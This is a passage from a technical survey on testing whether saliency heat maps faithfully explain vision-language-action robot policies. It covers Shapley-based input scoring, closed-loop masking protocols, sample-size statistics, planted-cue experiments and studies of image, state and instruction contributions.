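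The scores estimate Shapley values. The method restores the blocks in 128 random orders instead of every possible order, and runs the robot once after each change. In each order, a block scores 1 if restoring it turns failure into success, −1 if restoring it turns success into failure, and 0 otherwise. Its final score is the average across the orders.

With 20 blocks, each ordering takes 21 runs, including the one with everything replaced, so one task takes $128\times21=2{,}688$ runs. Testing every combination would take more than a million. Across the 30 tasks, sampling takes about 78,000 runs for each choice of replacement values, and Kim and Park used four choices. In an artificial game whose exact values they could calculate, 128 orderings gave an average error below 0.03 and a rank correlation above 0.89. This result supports the sampling but doesn't test whether the replacement values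 were suitable.

One weakness is that the phase boundaries stay at the same step numbers in every run. If a missing camera delays the robot by 20 steps, the "grasping" phase may begin while the arm is still reaching.

### What the re-runs found

Kim and Park then ran closed-loop deletion tests, which remove the top one to five blocks of each ranking, and insertion tests, which keep them. The table gives the area under each curve over that range, with 95% intervals from resampling tasks. Higher values are better in both columns.

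| Blocks ranked by | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| IMPACT-VLA | 0.810 (0.746–0.861) | 0.104 (0.050–0.163) |
| Removing one block at a time | 0.780 (0.697–0.851) | 0.017 (0.002–0.035) |
| Immediate action change | 0.670 (0.548–0.777) | 0.030 (0.002–0.062) |
| Random order | 0.278 (0.228–0.325) | 0.005 (0.001–0.009) |

IMPACT-VLA outperformed the ranking by immediate action change on both tests, and the intervals for the paired differences exclude zero. But the immediate ranking achieved about three quarters of IMPACT-VLA's improvement over random order on deletion, and about a quarter on insertion. The size of the immediate action change therefore seems to be a fair guide to which inputs the task needs, but a poor guide to which inputs are enough to complete it. Every method's insertion score is low because a robot given only a few intact blocks rarely succeeds.

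IMPACT-VLA had no clear advantage on deletion over removing one block at a time. That simpler method takes 21 runs per repetition for 20 blocks, so it is probably the better choice for someone who only wants to know which blocks are necessary.

The comparison partly favours IMPACT-VLA, because both its scores and the test are based on task success when inputs are replaced with average ones. The immediate ranking isn't based on task success, so its lower score is evidence that immediate and whole-episode effects differ, but doesn't show that the ranking is wrong about immediate effects.

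The rankings were fairly stable whether the camera images were replaced with average, grey, blurred or noisy ones, with rank correlations of 0.734 to 0.816 between pairs of rankings. Some of this agreement may arise because Kim and Park apparently replaced the robot state and instruction in the same way each time. They describe the four variants only for camera images.

In 25 of the 30 tasks, the most important input changed at least once between neighbouring phases. In LIBERO-Spatial, the wrist camera mattered most early and the robot state later. In LIBERO-Goal, the instruction mattered early, as expected, because every task starts from the same scene. A heat map from one moment of a reach may therefore not show which inputs matter in the rest of the episode, even if it is faithful for that moment.

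### Succeeding by another route

A robot that loses an input early may make up for it later, and Kim and Park distinguish two kinds of recovery. In behavioural recovery, the gripper moves back towards its original path. In functional recovery, a later input contributes more to task success when the early input is missing than when it is present.

Suppose the robot succeeds in 100% of runs with all its inputs, 90% without the early table view, 95% without the late wrist view, and 40% without either. The late wrist view then raises the success rate by 50 percentage points when the early table view is missing, but by only 5 when it is present. The difference of 45 points is the functional recovery effect.

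Kim and Park looked for functional and behavioural recovery in pairs of blocks that appeared redundant. Functional recovery occurred in 81.3% of these pairs, and 62.5% of the pairs showed it without behavioural recovery. In the control pairs, whose interactions were close to zero, behavioural recovery occurred in 50% of cases but functional recovery in only 18.8%. Since either kind of recovery can occur without the other, a tester can't use the distance from the original path as a substitute for task success.

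These rates need some caution because the method compares gripper positions at the same step number, so a robot that follows its original path a little late counts as having left it. The high rate of functional recovery is also partly a result of how Kim and Park selected these pairs, as they acknowledge. They chose pairs with a negative interaction, which is nearly the same thing as functional recovery.

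The same problem affects their finding that later blocks contributed 3.3 times as much when an earlier block was missing. They calculated this figure for pairs with negative interactions, and a negative interaction means, by definition, that the later block contributes more when the earlier one is missing. Fresh runs on 38 of the apparently redundant pairs provide better evidence. The average interaction in those runs was still negative, at −0.066 (95% interval −0.106 to −0.029).

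IMPACT-VLA tests one policy in one simulator, with one starting state and one successful reference run per task. It doesn't explain failures or test heat maps. A high score for the table camera during the approach doesn't show whether the policy used the cup, its shadow or the robot's own arm.

### Masking a heat map's top regions throughout a run

Some experiments mask particular regions throughout an episode, but they choose the regions without using a heat map. *See like a Robot* comes close to testing one. Its policy receives 3D coordinates, and a gradient map of them highlighted the target object. Masking the coordinates of the target and the robot lowered success on eight pick-and-place tasks from 52.9% to 42.1%, roughly ten points below the rates with the control masks. But the mask followed the outlines of the object and robot rather than the gradient scores, so the result would have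 been the same whatever the map had highlighted.

A direct test of a spatial heat map could work as follows.

1. Choose the starting states in advance, including some from which the intact policy fails, and give each one a fixed noise seed.
2. At every query, compute the heat map from the current unmasked images.
3. Hide the highest-scoring 10% of the total image area across all cameras, using a fill that has passed its own control, and send the masked images to the policy.
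4. Let the robot execute the chunk, then repeat steps 2 and 3 until the episode ends.
5. Repeat the episode from the same state and seed with intact images, and again with each control ranking in place of the map.
6. Compare success across the paired runs, then repeat with 5% and 20% of the area hidden.

A slow saliency method can be used in simulation because the simulator can be paused while each map is computed. Each ISS map takes 5.18 seconds, so at 28 queries per episode, the maps for one episode take about two and a half minutes.

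#### Following objects as they move

Recomputing the map at every query tests the saliency method as a developer would use it. But the highlights may shift between queries, so that the cup is hidden at one query and visible at the next. The policy can then aim for the cup whenever it is visible, and the robot may succeed even though the policy needs to see the cup.

To test a claim about a particular object, such as a cup, the tester should compute the map once at the start of each phase and attach the mask to whatever object it covers. A mask fixed in image coordinates would soon cover bare table while the cup was visible elsewhere. A simulator can label every pixel with its object and follow the cup through each camera view, even after the gripper lifts it. On a real robot, tracking software can do this using the unmasked images. Each phase should start at an event, such as the gripper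 closing, so that a delayed robot doesn't enter the next phase early.

A control mask must stay on the same region for as long as the map's mask does. If a control masks a new random 10% of the image at every query, it will cover any given part of the cup at only about 3 of 28 queries, while the mask from a steady map may hide the cup at all 28. The map's mask could then hurt the robot's performance more just because it stayed in place. A fair random control picks one region of the same size at the start and keeps it covered as it moves in the image.

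#### Pairing the runs

A fair comparison between conditions needs the same policy noise as well as the same starting scene. Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, ran π0.5 on four simulated tasks to test a method for rescuing failing episodes. Without the rescue method, three runs from the same scene included both successes and failures in 39% to 60% of scenes, depending on the task. When they also fixed the policy's noise, all three runs had the same outcome in each of the 100 scenes they tried.

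When Sheng and colleagues reran successful runs of a task that required hitting a block with a hammer, 36.8% failed. If a tester collected only successful runs of this task, masked the hammer and saw 37% of them fail, the mask might have had no effect. The tester should therefore fix the noise or include a second unmasked run as a control.

All conditions should also run in the same session. Eleven separate launches of the same 324 episodes, with identical code, gave success rates that differed by up to 14.5 percentage points. If the episodes were independent, random sampling would explain a range of about 9 points. It explains somewhat more here because each scene appeared three times. Sheng and colleagues could not identify the cause of the rest.

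Fixing the noise doesn't keep the two runs alike once an action differs between them, because the same random numbers then apply to a different scene. A mask could look harmful by chance with one seed, so the test still needs many seeds.

#### When the two kinds of test disagree

A map might do well on recorded frames but no better than its controls in the closed loop, possibly because the policy corrects the errors. The tester can check this by masking the region at one query only, restoring it, and letting the robot continue. If masking shifts the action by 4 cm and the robot still succeeds, the map was right about the action, but the task didn't depend on that movement. If masking one query has little effect but masking every query causes failure, the policy probably needs to see the region at some point but not at every query.

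### How many runs are enough

Each run yields only a success or a failure, so the results are noisy. For a true success rate of 80% and 50 independent runs, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{50}}\approx0.057$$

or 5.7 percentage points. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval, which works better than the usual approximation at rates close to 0 or 1. For 40 successes in 50 runs, it extends from 67% to 89%. The difference between two unpaired conditions is noisier still, with a standard error of 8 points if both succeed in about 80% of runs.

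*RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, recommends at least 100 episodes per task to detect differences smaller than 10 percentage points. That seems too few unless the episodes are paired. According to *Physical AI* (2026), distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per policy, with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

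Pairing can reduce this number considerably. Let $u$ be the share of starts from which only the run with the control mask succeeds, and $w$ the share from which only the run with the map's mask succeeds. With $n$ pairs, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{u+w-(u-w)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose the robot succeeds in 80% of runs with the control mask and 70% with the map's mask.

| | Unrelated outcomes | Closely related outcomes |
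|---|---|---|
| Only the control run succeeds ($u$) | 24% | 12% |
| Only the map run succeeds ($w$) | 14% | 2% |
| Standard error with 50 pairs | 8.6 points | 5.1 points |
| Pairs needed to detect the 10-point difference | about 290 | about 100 |

The saving depends on how often the same starts are easy or hard under both masks. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) makes the same point about economic simulations, where shared seeds help only if the outcomes are positively correlated.

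LIBERO has only 50 fixed starting states per task (*Beyond Reconstruction*, 2026), so it is difficult to collect 100 pairs for a single task. With π0.5, a tester can reuse each state with new noise, but results from the same state aren't independent and should stay together when resampling. OpenVLA-OFT has no such noise, so rerunning it from the same 50 states adds almost nothing. The tester then has to create new starting states or make the claim about a whole suite of ten tasks, which provides 500 pairs.

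The full test has 16 conditions, with the map and four control rankings each tested at three mask sizes, plus one intact condition. At 100 starts per condition, each task needs 1,600 runs, fewer than IMPACT-VLA needs for a task with 20 blocks. For comparison, *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) uses 200 simulated runs for each combination of task, policy and condition.

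Sequential tests can further reduce the number of runs by checking the evidence as it accumulates and stopping once it is strong enough. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports up to 70% fewer runs than with standard fixed-size tests. It also reports that giving partial credit for progress distinguished policies sooner than scoring success alone. For the cup task, a tester could record whether the robot reached the cup, grasped it, lifted it and placed it, which would also show the stage at which a mask disrupted the task.

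On a real arm, the tester can't reproduce a starting state exactly, and performance may drift between sessions. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), one trained policy succeeded from 7 of 10 object placements and, six days later, from only 2 of the same 10. The tester should therefore do the intact, map-masked and control-masked runs back to back at each placement, in random order. If each condition were run on a different day, a drop that large could easily be mistaken for the effect of a mask.

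## Testing maps where the true cause is known

A deletion test can contradict a heat map without showing which of the two is wrong. If the map highlights the cup but blurring the cup doesn't change the policy's action, the map may be unfaithful, or the blur may have left the cup's colour visible. The tester can't check which explanation is right, because normally nobody knows what a trained policy's action depended on.

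Researchers can identify the true cause of an action by editing the scene so that each possible cause would send the arm to a different place, then watching where it goes. They can also train a policy on data with a planted shortcut, confirm from its behaviour that it follows the shortcut, and check whether the saliency map highlights it.

### Why policies learn the wrong cue

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a network that learns to drive by imitating a person. Its camera image includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can reach a low training error by braking only when the light is on, and it then drives badly on a real road. The same network drives well if the dashboard is masked during training.

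They produced the same effect in three Atari games by printing the player's previous action on the screen. In Pong, the policy that saw the printed action predicted held-out demonstrations better than one that didn't, but it earned lower rewards when it played. They also reproduce results from a driving simulator, where a network given the car's past positions predicted the demonstrations better than one without them, but covered little more than half the distance and had almost twice as many collisions.

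A low error on recorded data therefore can't rule out a shortcut, as *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) also points out. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes copying the previous action as a widespread problem in policies that see several past frames. A VLA that sees only the current frame may get a similar cue from the pose of its arm, which shows how far a familiar movement has progressed.

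The brake light causes the network to brake, so a faithful map of the network should highlight it, even though the light comes on because the driver brakes.

### Moving the object

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) edited scenes to find out what determines where a VLA reaches. They tested six policies on LIBERO-Object tasks, in which the requested object is always in the same place during training. They recorded where the gripper first closed instead of whether the task succeeded.

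The first edit swaps the positions of the requested object and another object but keeps the instruction. An arm that still goes to the old place has not responded to the move, but it could be following either the familiar scene or the familiar instruction. To separate these, the second edit keeps the original scene and requests a different object in it. A policy that follows the scene goes to the original task's location. A policy that uses the instruction to recall a place goes to where the newly requested object stood in training, and one that locates the object in the image goes to the object itself.

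The table shows the share of episodes in which the gripper first closed at each place, with 100 or 200 episodes for each combination of policy and edit.

| Policy | Object moved: old place | Object moved: the object | New request: original task's place | New request: object's training place | New request: the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| TurboVLA | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
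| SmolVLA | 100% | 0% | 83.5% | 15% | 0% |
| π0-FAST | 99.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0% |
| π0 | 98.5% | 0% | 0% | 98.5% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 60.5% | 21% | 18% | 78.5% | 1% |

OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA mostly follow the scene, while the three π policies mostly use the instruction to recall a location. Only π0.5 ever reached the moved object.

#### Where attention goes

The researchers then measured the attention from the words naming an object to each patch of the main camera image. In π0.5, this attention follows the object. When they moved a wine bottle, the share of attention on its new position rose from 0% to 30%. Across nine moved objects, the patches showing the object received 6.4 times the image's average attention when the instruction named that object, and 1.3 times when it named something else. In the four other policies measured, these patches received between 0.8 and 1.5 times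 the average when the instruction named the object.

The researchers measured both attention and reaching in the scenes with a new request, so these scenes allow the most direct comparison. In π0.5, the requested object received 4.5 times the average attention, and the object now standing where the requested object stood in training received 2.3 times. But the gripper first closed on the requested object in only 2 of 200 episodes. A policy can therefore attend strongly to an object without reaching for it.

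#### Cutting the routes from instruction to action

π0.5 may have located the object but not used that information. To test this, *Seeing Is Not Reaching* blocks two pathways from the instruction to the action tokens by setting selected attention weights to zero in every layer. In the grounding pathway, image tokens take in information from the instruction, and action tokens then attend to the image tokens. In the direct pathway, action tokens attend to the instruction directly. Blocking one pathway leaves the image, the instruction and the other pathway unchanged.

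The results for π0.5 come from 200 episodes per condition with the object moved.

| | No cut | Grounding pathway cut | Direct pathway cut | Both cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First closes on the moved object | 29 | 0 | 64 | 4 |
| First closes at its training place | 119 | 112 | 61 | 86 |
| Tasks completed | 15 | 5 | 81 | 8 |
| Action tokens' attention to the object | 1 | 0.54 | 1.04 | – |

(The first row leaves out two of the five tasks, because the swap put the object in a place that was familiar from other tasks. The third row includes them, which is why it can show more completed tasks than reaches. The last row gives the median ratio to the value with no cut.)

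Cutting the grounding pathway eliminated reaches to the moved object, so the policy had been using the object location it found through that pathway. Cutting the direct pathway more than doubled these reaches, so the instruction had also been steering the arm towards the object's old position. General damage to the policy is unlikely to explain the second result, because π0.5 still reached objects in their training positions in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct pathway cut. The evidence against general damage is slightly weaker for the grounding cut. In a repeat with 250 episodes in the original scenes, the arm reached the object in 213, but nearly all the failures came from one task.

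An attention map of π0.5 would thus correctly show that the object contributed to the action but mislead readers about where the arm was going. Cutting the direct pathway changed the arm's destination in many episodes but raised the action tokens' attention to the object by only about 4%, which is a further problem for the map from those tokens. This measurement covers only the object's patches at the first query of each episode, so the map may have changed elsewhere in the image.

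The attention to the name still provided information that behaviour alone did not. π0 also returns to the object's old place, but its attention to the name doesn't follow the object, and it reached at most a handful of moved objects when either pathway was cut. A policy can therefore fail in the same way because it doesn't locate the object or because something else overrides the location it found.

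The researchers used this difference to correct π0.5 while it runs. If $v$ is the correction that the network computes at a denoising step, $v_g$ the part that disappears when the grounding pathway is cut, and $v_d$ the part that disappears when the direct pathway is cut, their method uses

$$\tilde v = v + 5v_g - v_d$$

Over ten tasks with moved objects, the arm reached the object in 52.6% of episodes with this correction and in 22.0% without it. The robot completed the task in 40.8% of episodes with the correction, compared with 16.6% without it. For four objects whose names drew attention to them, it added between 21 and 36 reaches in 50 episodes. It added none for the barbecue sauce, whose name didn't draw attention to it. Whether an object's name draws attention to it seems to be a decent guide to whether π0.5 *could* reach it, at least for these five objects.

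The study didn't test gradient or perturbation maps. Its edits can't be used to score a map region by region, because they show that OpenVLA-OFT follows the scene but not which part of the scene it uses. A planted cue can provide that information.

### How well maps reveal a planted cue

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted cues in the training images of image classifiers. In one task, a network estimated a child's developmental stage from a hand X-ray, and every training image from the pre-puberty group carried a hospital tag. They also used a striped pattern and a blurred background as cues.

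Before testing any maps, the researchers checked that the network used the cue. They added the tag to images that the network had assigned to other groups and counted how often its prediction switched to the pre-puberty group. They classed a network as relying on the tag if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue and class.

They then compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the tag. The scores are structural similarities, where 1 means identical.

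| Method and network | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Gradient, ignores the tag | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Guided backpropagation, relies on the tag | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Guided backpropagation, ignores the tag | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it. But they resembled the ideal map almost as much when the network ignored the tag, and on dog breeds the gradient map was slightly closer to the ideal in that case. Some of this similarity may come from areas that are blank in both maps. Still, a high score on the tag isn't enough to conclude that the network used it. The methods did worse with the blurred background, which has no distinct shape to highlight.

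All of this assumes the tester knows about the tag. To study unknown cues, Adebayo and colleagues compared maps from the two kinds of network on images without the tag. They conclude that the maps wouldn't alert anyone to such a cue. But for plain gradients, the similarity between the two networks' maps was only 0.32 to 0.42, which they class as weak. The maps did differ, though a person with only the faulty network would have nothing to compare them with.

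Their study of 200 people is better evidence. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Those who hadn't been warned about planted cues gave a faulty classifier a median rating of 3 with gradient maps and 4 with no explanation, and no type of explanation led them to reject it conclusively. Warned participants gave the same median ratings in these two conditions. They rejected the faulty classifier only when shown results from a method that tests for a named concept, such as "tag".

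*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. Either way, developers can't count on a heat map to reveal a shortcut they don't already suspect.

### A planted marker for a robot

The same design works for a VLA. Suppose the instruction is "pick up the red cup", and a red cup and a blue cup are randomly assigned to two fixed spots, one on the left and one on the right. In training, a card at the back of the table is green when the red cup is on the left and yellow when the red cup is on the right, so the policy can choose a side using either the card or the cups.

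1. Fine-tune one policy on these demonstrations and a second on the same demonstrations with the card's colour chosen at random.
2. Run both policies in about 100 scenes where the card and the red cup indicate opposite sides. The first policy should go to the card's side in at least 85% of runs, and the second in fewer than 10%.
3. On recorded frames from early in the reach, change only the card's colour, then swap only the cups' colours, using the same starting noise. Keep the frames in which the first policy's sideways target follows the card and hardly responds to the cups.
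4. Compute every saliency method's map on those frames for both policies, using the sideways position as the output where the method allows it.
5. Compare the average score per patch on the card with that on the red cup.

If the first policy fails step 2, the red cup was probably too easy to recognise. Giving the cups more similar colours and training again should make the card more useful.

With $\bar s_m$ for the average score on the marker and $\bar s_o$ for that on the object, the marker's share is

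$$m=\frac{\bar s_m}{\bar s_m+\bar s_o}$$

Averaging per patch prevents the larger region from scoring higher just because of its size. If the card covers 6 patches with a total score of 30, and the cup covers 20 patches with a total of 40, the averages are 5 and 2, and $m$ is 0.71. With totals instead of averages, $m$ would be 0.43, suggesting that the cup mattered more.

A good method gives a high $m$ for the first policy and a clearly lower $m$ for the second. If both values are high, the method probably responds to bright cards whether or not the policy uses them, like the maps that highlighted an unused hospital tag.

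The card should be at least as large as the coarsest map's squares, and at least one square away from the cups. In a 7-by-7 ISS map of a 224-pixel image, each square is 32 pixels wide. ISS might also miss the card because blur preserves its colour. Repeating the experiment with two patterns in the same colours would show whether the blur was the cause.

Passing the test shows that a method can find a compact, visible cue in one policy. Real shortcuts may be spread over the whole image, like the lighting or the camera angle, and the result with blurred backgrounds suggests that maps will be worse at revealing those.

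### Known answers in vision-language models

Planting a cue requires training a new model. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* by searching for cases where they can establish what evidence an existing model uses. They start with X-rays on which experts have boxed the findings, and ask a vision-language model whether a finding is present.

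An example is included in MedGround-Bench only if the model answers correctly, its answer flips when an image editor removes the finding from the box around it, and its answer stays the same when the editor changes the area outside the box. The benchmark has 3,940 examples across six models, 1,880 with direct answers and 2,060 with step-by-step reasoning.

None of 11 existing saliency methods was consistently faithful on it. The table shows some of the results for direct answers. Overlap is the area shared by the map's box and the expert's box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. Precision is the share of the map's box that lies inside the expert's box.

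| Method | Overlap, ImaGenome | Precision, ImaGenome | Overlap, VinDR-CXR | Overlap, PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 2.7% | 12.7% | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 11.7% | 46.4% | 9.4% | 13.1% |
| RISE | 19.2% | 50.4% | 10.1% | 16.8% |
| Occlusion | 22.2% | 60.3% | 13.6% | 20.6% |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2% | 39.3% | 7.7% | 22.7% |
| MedFocus (the researchers' own) | 54.3% | 64.7% | 14.9% | 33.0% |

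Gradient-weighted attention had the best overlap of the existing methods on two of the three datasets. But its boxes contained essentially all of the expert's box every time, and its precision was almost equal to its overlap. A box around the whole X-ray would produce the same pattern, so the method may have located very little.

The fixed threshold used to turn maps into boxes also lowered some methods' scores. When Xiong and colleagues tuned it separately for each method and model, average overlap rose from 13.2% to 26.4% for integrated gradients and from 20.4% to 25.8% for occlusion. The fixed threshold had therefore caused much of the gap between the two. MedFocus still scored higher, at 37.9%. It masks whole anatomical regions and measures the change in the answer's probability, an approach that suits a benchmark whose boxes often cover such regions. On VinDR-CXR, it beat occlusion by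 only 1.2 points.

The expert's box is also an imperfect record of what the model uses. The edits show that something inside the box matters, but the model may use only part of it. If it uses a fifth of the box, a map that highlights exactly that fifth has an overlap of 20% and a precision of 100%. Precision is therefore the fairer measure for small highlights, and occlusion does much better on precision than on overlap. The checks also discard most of the data. For one of the models, only 2.3% of examples had a correct answer that depended on the box, so the results may not represent its ordinary answers.

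Zimmermann and Boussard (*Needle in a Patched Haystack*, 2025) also use a dataset and measures to test how well maps of vision-language models locate the relevant patches, or "needles". They criticise maps based on the similarity between image patches and words, as used by the document-search system ColPali. In their experiments, these maps were fragile and often highlighted spurious patches. However, a needle is only a known answer to check a map against if the model couldn't have responded correctly without it.

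Robot testers could use the X-ray procedure without training anything. In a simulator, they would keep only the frames where removing the cup changes the action but changing everything irrelevant does not, and score the saliency maps on those frames.

### The Nuisance Mass Ratio

The Nuisance Mass Ratio skips this selection. In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang and colleagues define it as

$$\mathrm{NMR}_k=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{|H_k\cap\Omega_{\mathrm{nuis}}|}{|H_k|}\right]$$

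where $H_k$ contains the highest-scoring parts of the ISS map, up to a cut-off of $k$ percent, and $\Omega_{\mathrm{nuis}}$ contains everything irrelevant to the task. A ratio of 0.3 means that 30% of the top-scoring area lies on things like the wall or unrelated objects.

They computed the ratio for π0.5 on 41 simulated tasks, 18 of them in its training data and 23 not. Each task had five random seeds with 25 trials per seed. Across the 205 task-seed pairs, the ratio's correlation with the success rate was −0.77 at a cut-off of 10%, the strongest correlation of the five cut-offs they tried. They describe the correlations at the extreme cut-offs as only slightly weaker, so choosing the best one probably didn't inflate the result much.

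A correlation of −0.77 corresponds to about 59% of the variance in success, which would make the ratio a useful warning sign. But the five points for each task aren't independent. Counting each task once gives a 95% interval of about −0.87 to −0.61, compared with −0.82 to −0.71 when treating all 205 points as independent.

Pooling familiar and new tasks also adds to the correlation. The policy succeeded in 59% of trials on familiar tasks and 24% on new ones, so any quantity that differs between the two groups will correlate with success. If success rates within each group had a standard deviation of 25 points, this difference alone could produce a correlation no stronger than −0.57. Pooling therefore probably doesn't explain the whole result, but separate correlations for the two groups would be more convincing.

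All the points also come from one policy, so the experiment compared tasks rather than robots. It doesn't show that the ratio can be used to pick the better of two policies, although Zhang and colleagues write in their summary for a general audience that robots relying more on irrelevant details were less successful.

The ratio can help predict success even if the maps are unfaithful, so its correlation with success doesn't show that they are faithful. In a task with small objects, irrelevant things fill more of the image. If they cover 80% of the image in one task and 50% in another, even random scores give ratios of about 0.8 and 0.5. Small objects are probably also harder to grasp, so the ratios from random maps could predict failure. Testers should check how well the irrelevant area alone predicts success, and whether adding the ratio improves that prediction.

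The fixed cut-off can also make a good policy look bad. The top 10% of a 7-by-7 map is about five squares. If the policy uses only the square containing the cup, the cut-off still selects four others, and if those fall on the background, the ratio is 0.8. The ratio also depends on accurate outlines. The simulator supplied exact ones, but on a real robot they would come from segmentation software, which can make errors.

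A low ratio can't prove a map faithful either. A program that ignores the policy and outlines the robot and whatever object the instruction names would have a ratio of zero for every policy, including one that closes its gripper on an empty table. The name attention of π0.5 has nearly the same problem, since it picked out the requested object in scenes where the arm almost never went to that object. Overlap with the right object is evidence of faithfulness only on frames where the policy's behaviour has already shown that it depends on that object. Even then, the same method should highlight the card when applied to a policy that follows the card.

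## Language, robot state and other causes an image map omits

An image map divides importance among pixels, so it can't show that an action came mainly from the instruction, the joint angles or a memorised motion. Blurring the cup might move the predicted gripper position by 4 cm in one frame and 0.1 cm in another, but if the tester divides each map by its own highest score before colouring it, the cup is bright red in both. Attention maps can mislead in the same way even without this rescaling, because attention weights add up to 1 however little they affect the action. As with deletion curves, the tester should therefore first measure how much the whole image affects the action.

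### Measuring each input's share

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Causality-aware Infer-diagnose-refine Framework for Test-time Modality Adaptation in VLA Models*, make such a measurement at every step of a task. (They are not the group behind ISS.) They query the policy with intact inputs, then with the images set to zero, then with the robot state set to zero. The image's share is

$$R_{\mathrm{img}}=\frac{E_{\mathrm{img}}}{E_{\mathrm{img}}+E_{\mathrm{state}}}$$

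where $E_{\mathrm{img}}$ and $E_{\mathrm{state}}$ are the distances that the action moves without the image and without the state. For X-VLA, the averages differ widely between simulated environments.

| Environment | Image effect | State effect | Image share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 0.67 | 1.59 | 29.6% |
| SIMPLER, WidowX arm | 0.62 | 0.76 | 44.9% |
| CALVIN | 0.61 | 0.60 | 50.4% |
| SIMPLER, Google robot (visual matching) | 0.99 | 0.07 | 93.4% |

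The image's share is about three times as high on the Google robot as on LIBERO, but its effect is only about one and a half times as large. The share is higher mostly because the robot's state hardly matters on the Google robot, so a tester should report the distances along with the shares. On LIBERO, the image had the larger share in π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT and VLA-Adapter, but not in X-VLA. The image's share in π0.5 also changed around when the gripper closed and opened, which fits IMPACT-VLA's finding that the most important input often changes between phases.

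This calculation keeps the instruction fixed, so X-VLA's 29.6% is a share of the image and state effects only. It also removes one input at a time, which underrates inputs that can stand in for each other. In an invented example, replacing whole inputs moves the action by these distances:

| Replaced inputs | Action distance |
|---|---|
| Image | 1 cm |
| State | 1 cm |
| Instruction | 2 cm |
| Image and state | 6 cm |
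| Image and instruction | 3 cm |
| State and instruction | 3 cm |
| All three | 8 cm |

Dividing each input's individual effect by the sum of these effects gives the instruction 50%, and the image and state 25% each. But this policy can get its arm's position from either the image or the state, and it makes large errors only when both are missing. Shapley values give the image and state 3 cm each and the instruction 2 cm, or 37.5%, 37.5% and 25%.

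A reasonable procedure for a set of recorded frames is as follows.

1. Replace the images from all cameras, the robot state and the instruction, first singly, then in pairs, then all together. Use the same starting noise throughout.
2. Take the replacements from several other episodes, and repeat with a different kind of replacement, such as the average image and state. An input from another episode is realistic by itself, although the combination may not be.
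3. Calculate the total effect and each input's Shapley share. If the total is below the minimum effect set in advance, report only the total.
4. Swap the instruction for another one that is valid in the same scene, and record whether the action moves towards the newly named object.
5. Print the total and the shares beside the heat map. For perturbation maps, use one colour scale, in centimetres, for all frames.

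Steps 1 to 3 require eight predictions per noise draw for each set of replacements. With 20 draws, each set takes about 13 seconds per frame at the speed measured for π0.5.

### With the cameras blacked out

Some earlier work, mentioned at the start, found that actions keep a similar trend when the images are completely masked. However, *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that success fell to nearly zero with every camera blacked out. With only the third-person camera blacked out, three policies still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of trials using the wrist camera. A map of the third-person view could therefore look convincing in an episode that the policy would have completed without that view.

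Fei and colleagues nevertheless conclude that some models replay a memorised trajectory "instead of relying on visual feedback". That conclusion seems too strong given the blackout test. But near-zero success doesn't prove that the movement changed much either, since an arm that makes its usual reach and misses the bowl by 3 cm fails too. They report success rates but not action distances, so the experiment can't confirm or rule out a similar trend.

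A drop in success after changing the arm's starting pose doesn't show that a policy relies on the robot-state input, because a new pose also changes the images and calls for a different movement. In their tests, changing the initial joint angles lowered success from 94.2% to 6.6% for π0 and from 97.1% to 37.2% for OpenVLA-OFT, but also from 76.5% to 4.1% for OpenVLA, which doesn't receive the robot state. To isolate the state input, the tester has to change the numbers sent to the policy while leaving the arm where it is.

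### Removing or changing the instruction

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) ran more than 420,000 episodes with five VLAs and ACT, a policy that takes no instruction. They had written in the abstract of an earlier version, based on over 25,000 episodes and three models including ACT, that vision "completely dominates language" and that an empty instruction left task success at its normal level. The larger study contradicts the claim about empty instructions. The table compares its results for π0.5 with those of *Encoded but Not in Control*, which replaced either the nouns in the instruction or the whole instruction. The two studies' baselines differ, so each altered instruction should be compared with the correct one from the same study.

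| Study | Instruction | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant and colleagues | Correct | 91.0% | 91.0% | 92.6% | 86.4% |
| | Empty | 55.0% | 31.6% | 5.8% | 56.6% |
| *Encoded but Not in Control* | Correct | 98.8% | 98.2% | 98.0% | 92.4% |
| | Random nouns | 99.0% | 96.6% | 81.5% | 94.2% |
| | Random sentence | 66.4% | 64.9% | 11.7% | 78.6% |

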